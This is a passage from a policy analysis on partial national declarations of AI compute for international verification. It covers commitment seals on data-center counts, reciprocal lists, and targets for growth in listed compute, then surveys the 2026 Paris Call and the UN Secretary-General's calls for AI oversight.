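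The third danger is that a temporary arrangement becomes permanent. In 2025, 58 years after President Johnson's offer, states without nuclear weapons were still asking the nuclear-weapon states to accept wider inspections. Once the offers had helped to secure the treaty, the nuclear-weapon states had little to gain by expanding them. A state might likewise get most of the credit for its first list of data centers, which would leave it little reason to add more.

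One answer is to hold back part of the reward until the list grows. For example, a chip-exporting country could let Norland import more chips each time it listed more of its compute. Even a small permanent list may be better than nothing if it gives inspectors useful practice and nobody misreads it. But a list can also make a stricter agreement feel less urgent, and it is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

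### Terms that would limit false assurance

The most useful addition would be for Norland to declare its total compute, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, even if it opens only some sites to inspection. Analysts and whistleblowers could then test that figure.

Norland could also fix the contents of its sealed records without revealing the size of any one site. An ordinary hash can't be added to another hash, but some mathematical seals can be combined. If *x* is the number of H100-equivalents at a site and *r* is a secret random number, the seal is

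*g*<sup>*x*</sup> × *h*<sup>*r*</sup>,

calculated with large public numbers *g* and *h* and keeping only the remainder after division by a third. Multiplying the ten seals together gives a seal on the sum of the ten values of *x*. Norland then publishes that sum, 600,000, along with the sum of the random numbers, and anyone can check that they match. If it later opens one of the ten sites to inspectors, the count there has to match that site's own seal. Norland would also need to prove that no entry was negative, which cryptographers know how to do. None of this would reveal an eleventh site that Norland had never recorded.

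A defence ministry may object that the total reveals too much. Norland could round it to the nearest 100,000, which would add an error of at most 50,000. That is much smaller than the uncertainty in current outside estimates for a country like China.

Declaring the share of compute that is undeclared also reveals the total. If the list shows 900,000 H100-equivalents and Norland says that 40 per cent of its compute is missing, the total must be 900,000 / 0.6, or 1.5 million. The share is still worth printing on the front of every report, so that readers can see at once how much the inspectors could not have seen. Analysts can also check the share against their own estimates. If Norland claimed that only 5 per cent was missing, its total would be about 947,000, and analysts who put the true total between 1.2 and 1.8 million would know that the claim was false.

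Reciprocal lists would give each state a reason to keep its promises. Aarne and Petrie expect verification agreements to work partly through retaliation: if one state stops complying or proving that it complies, others can stop too. However, the states have to agree whether to match the share of compute they list or the amount they leave out. Suppose Norland's rival, Sudmark, has 1 million H100-equivalents. If both countries list 60 per cent, Norland keeps 600,000 off its list and Sudmark keeps 400,000. Sudmark would probably prefer a rule that neither side may leave out more than 400,000, which would require Norland to list another 200,000.

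Retaliation can also destroy an agreement quickly. If Norland removed one site and Sudmark responded by withdrawing its whole list, both would lose their evidence when they most wanted it. A better rule would let Sudmark remove only as much compute as Norland had removed, and only after a short period for talks.

States could also commit in advance to expand their lists, but a percentage target can be misleading when the stock of chips is growing fast. The table shows the case where Norland's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of world sales, and Norland raises the listed share by ten percentage points each year.

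| Time | Total H100-equivalents | Share on the list | Left off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 million | 60% | 600,000 |
| After one year | 3.75 million | 70% | 1.1 million |
| After two years | 9.4 million | 80% | 1.9 million |
| After three years | 23.4 million | 90% | 2.3 million |

Norland's unlisted compute almost quadruples even though it keeps every promise. To hold the unlisted amount at 600,000, it would have to list more than 97 per cent of its compute by the third year. A commitment meant to support a fixed ceiling on training runs should therefore cap the amount of unlisted compute. If the aim is only to stop one country from pulling ahead, the unlisted share may be a better measure, because other countries' compute is growing too.

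The agreement could also expire after three years unless the state had met its targets. That would prevent a weak list from being renewed out of habit, but a state that regretted joining could wait for the agreement to expire. If the state missed its targets, the agreement could instead renew existing inspections automatically and suspend the state's rewards, so that inspectors would keep the access they already had.

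### What governments asked for in 2026

Diplomats discussed AI verification repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, but the main texts deal with models and accidents, with no request that states declare their chips. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) was the most ambitious on verification. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed this joint appeal in September. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of ability. They did not say what the institution would verify, so its work could include inspecting data centers or testing finished models.

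The Paris Call followed on 9 November. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents. The text does not mention data centers or stocks of chips, and it sets no deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth.

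The word "verification" does not appear in every version of the Paris Call. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among the matters that need immediate results, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. This may only be a difference between drafts. Either way, the signatories did not commit to any method of checking one another.

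UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states on 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The framework would include "basic transparency requirements" and independent evaluation of advanced models, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the one-year goal.

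A partial compute declaration would go beyond what either initiative asks for but would be compatible with both. States could count it as one of Guterres's transparency requirements. The Paris Call's whistleblower channels could take reports of chips beyond a declared total. President Emmanuel Macron also told the Bridgetown summit that market access should depend on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles. If governments adopted that condition, they could also use it to reward states for expanding their lists.

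The countries with the most compute are the hardest to bring in. The United States and China have together received about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, but neither is among the signatories in the Dutch or Canadian text. Macron said on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government had signed, twice as many as on the Dutch list. In September President Donald Trump gathered leading executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Inspectors could still gain experience from a list without American or Chinese sites, but it would do little to reassure anyone about the countries most able to train the largest models.

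In another context, participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI processors that poorer countries could share. These pools could be good first sites for inspectors, because several governments would use each one and none would have much reason to put secret military work there. For the same reason, inspections that found no violations at the pools would reveal very little about a country's other data centers.
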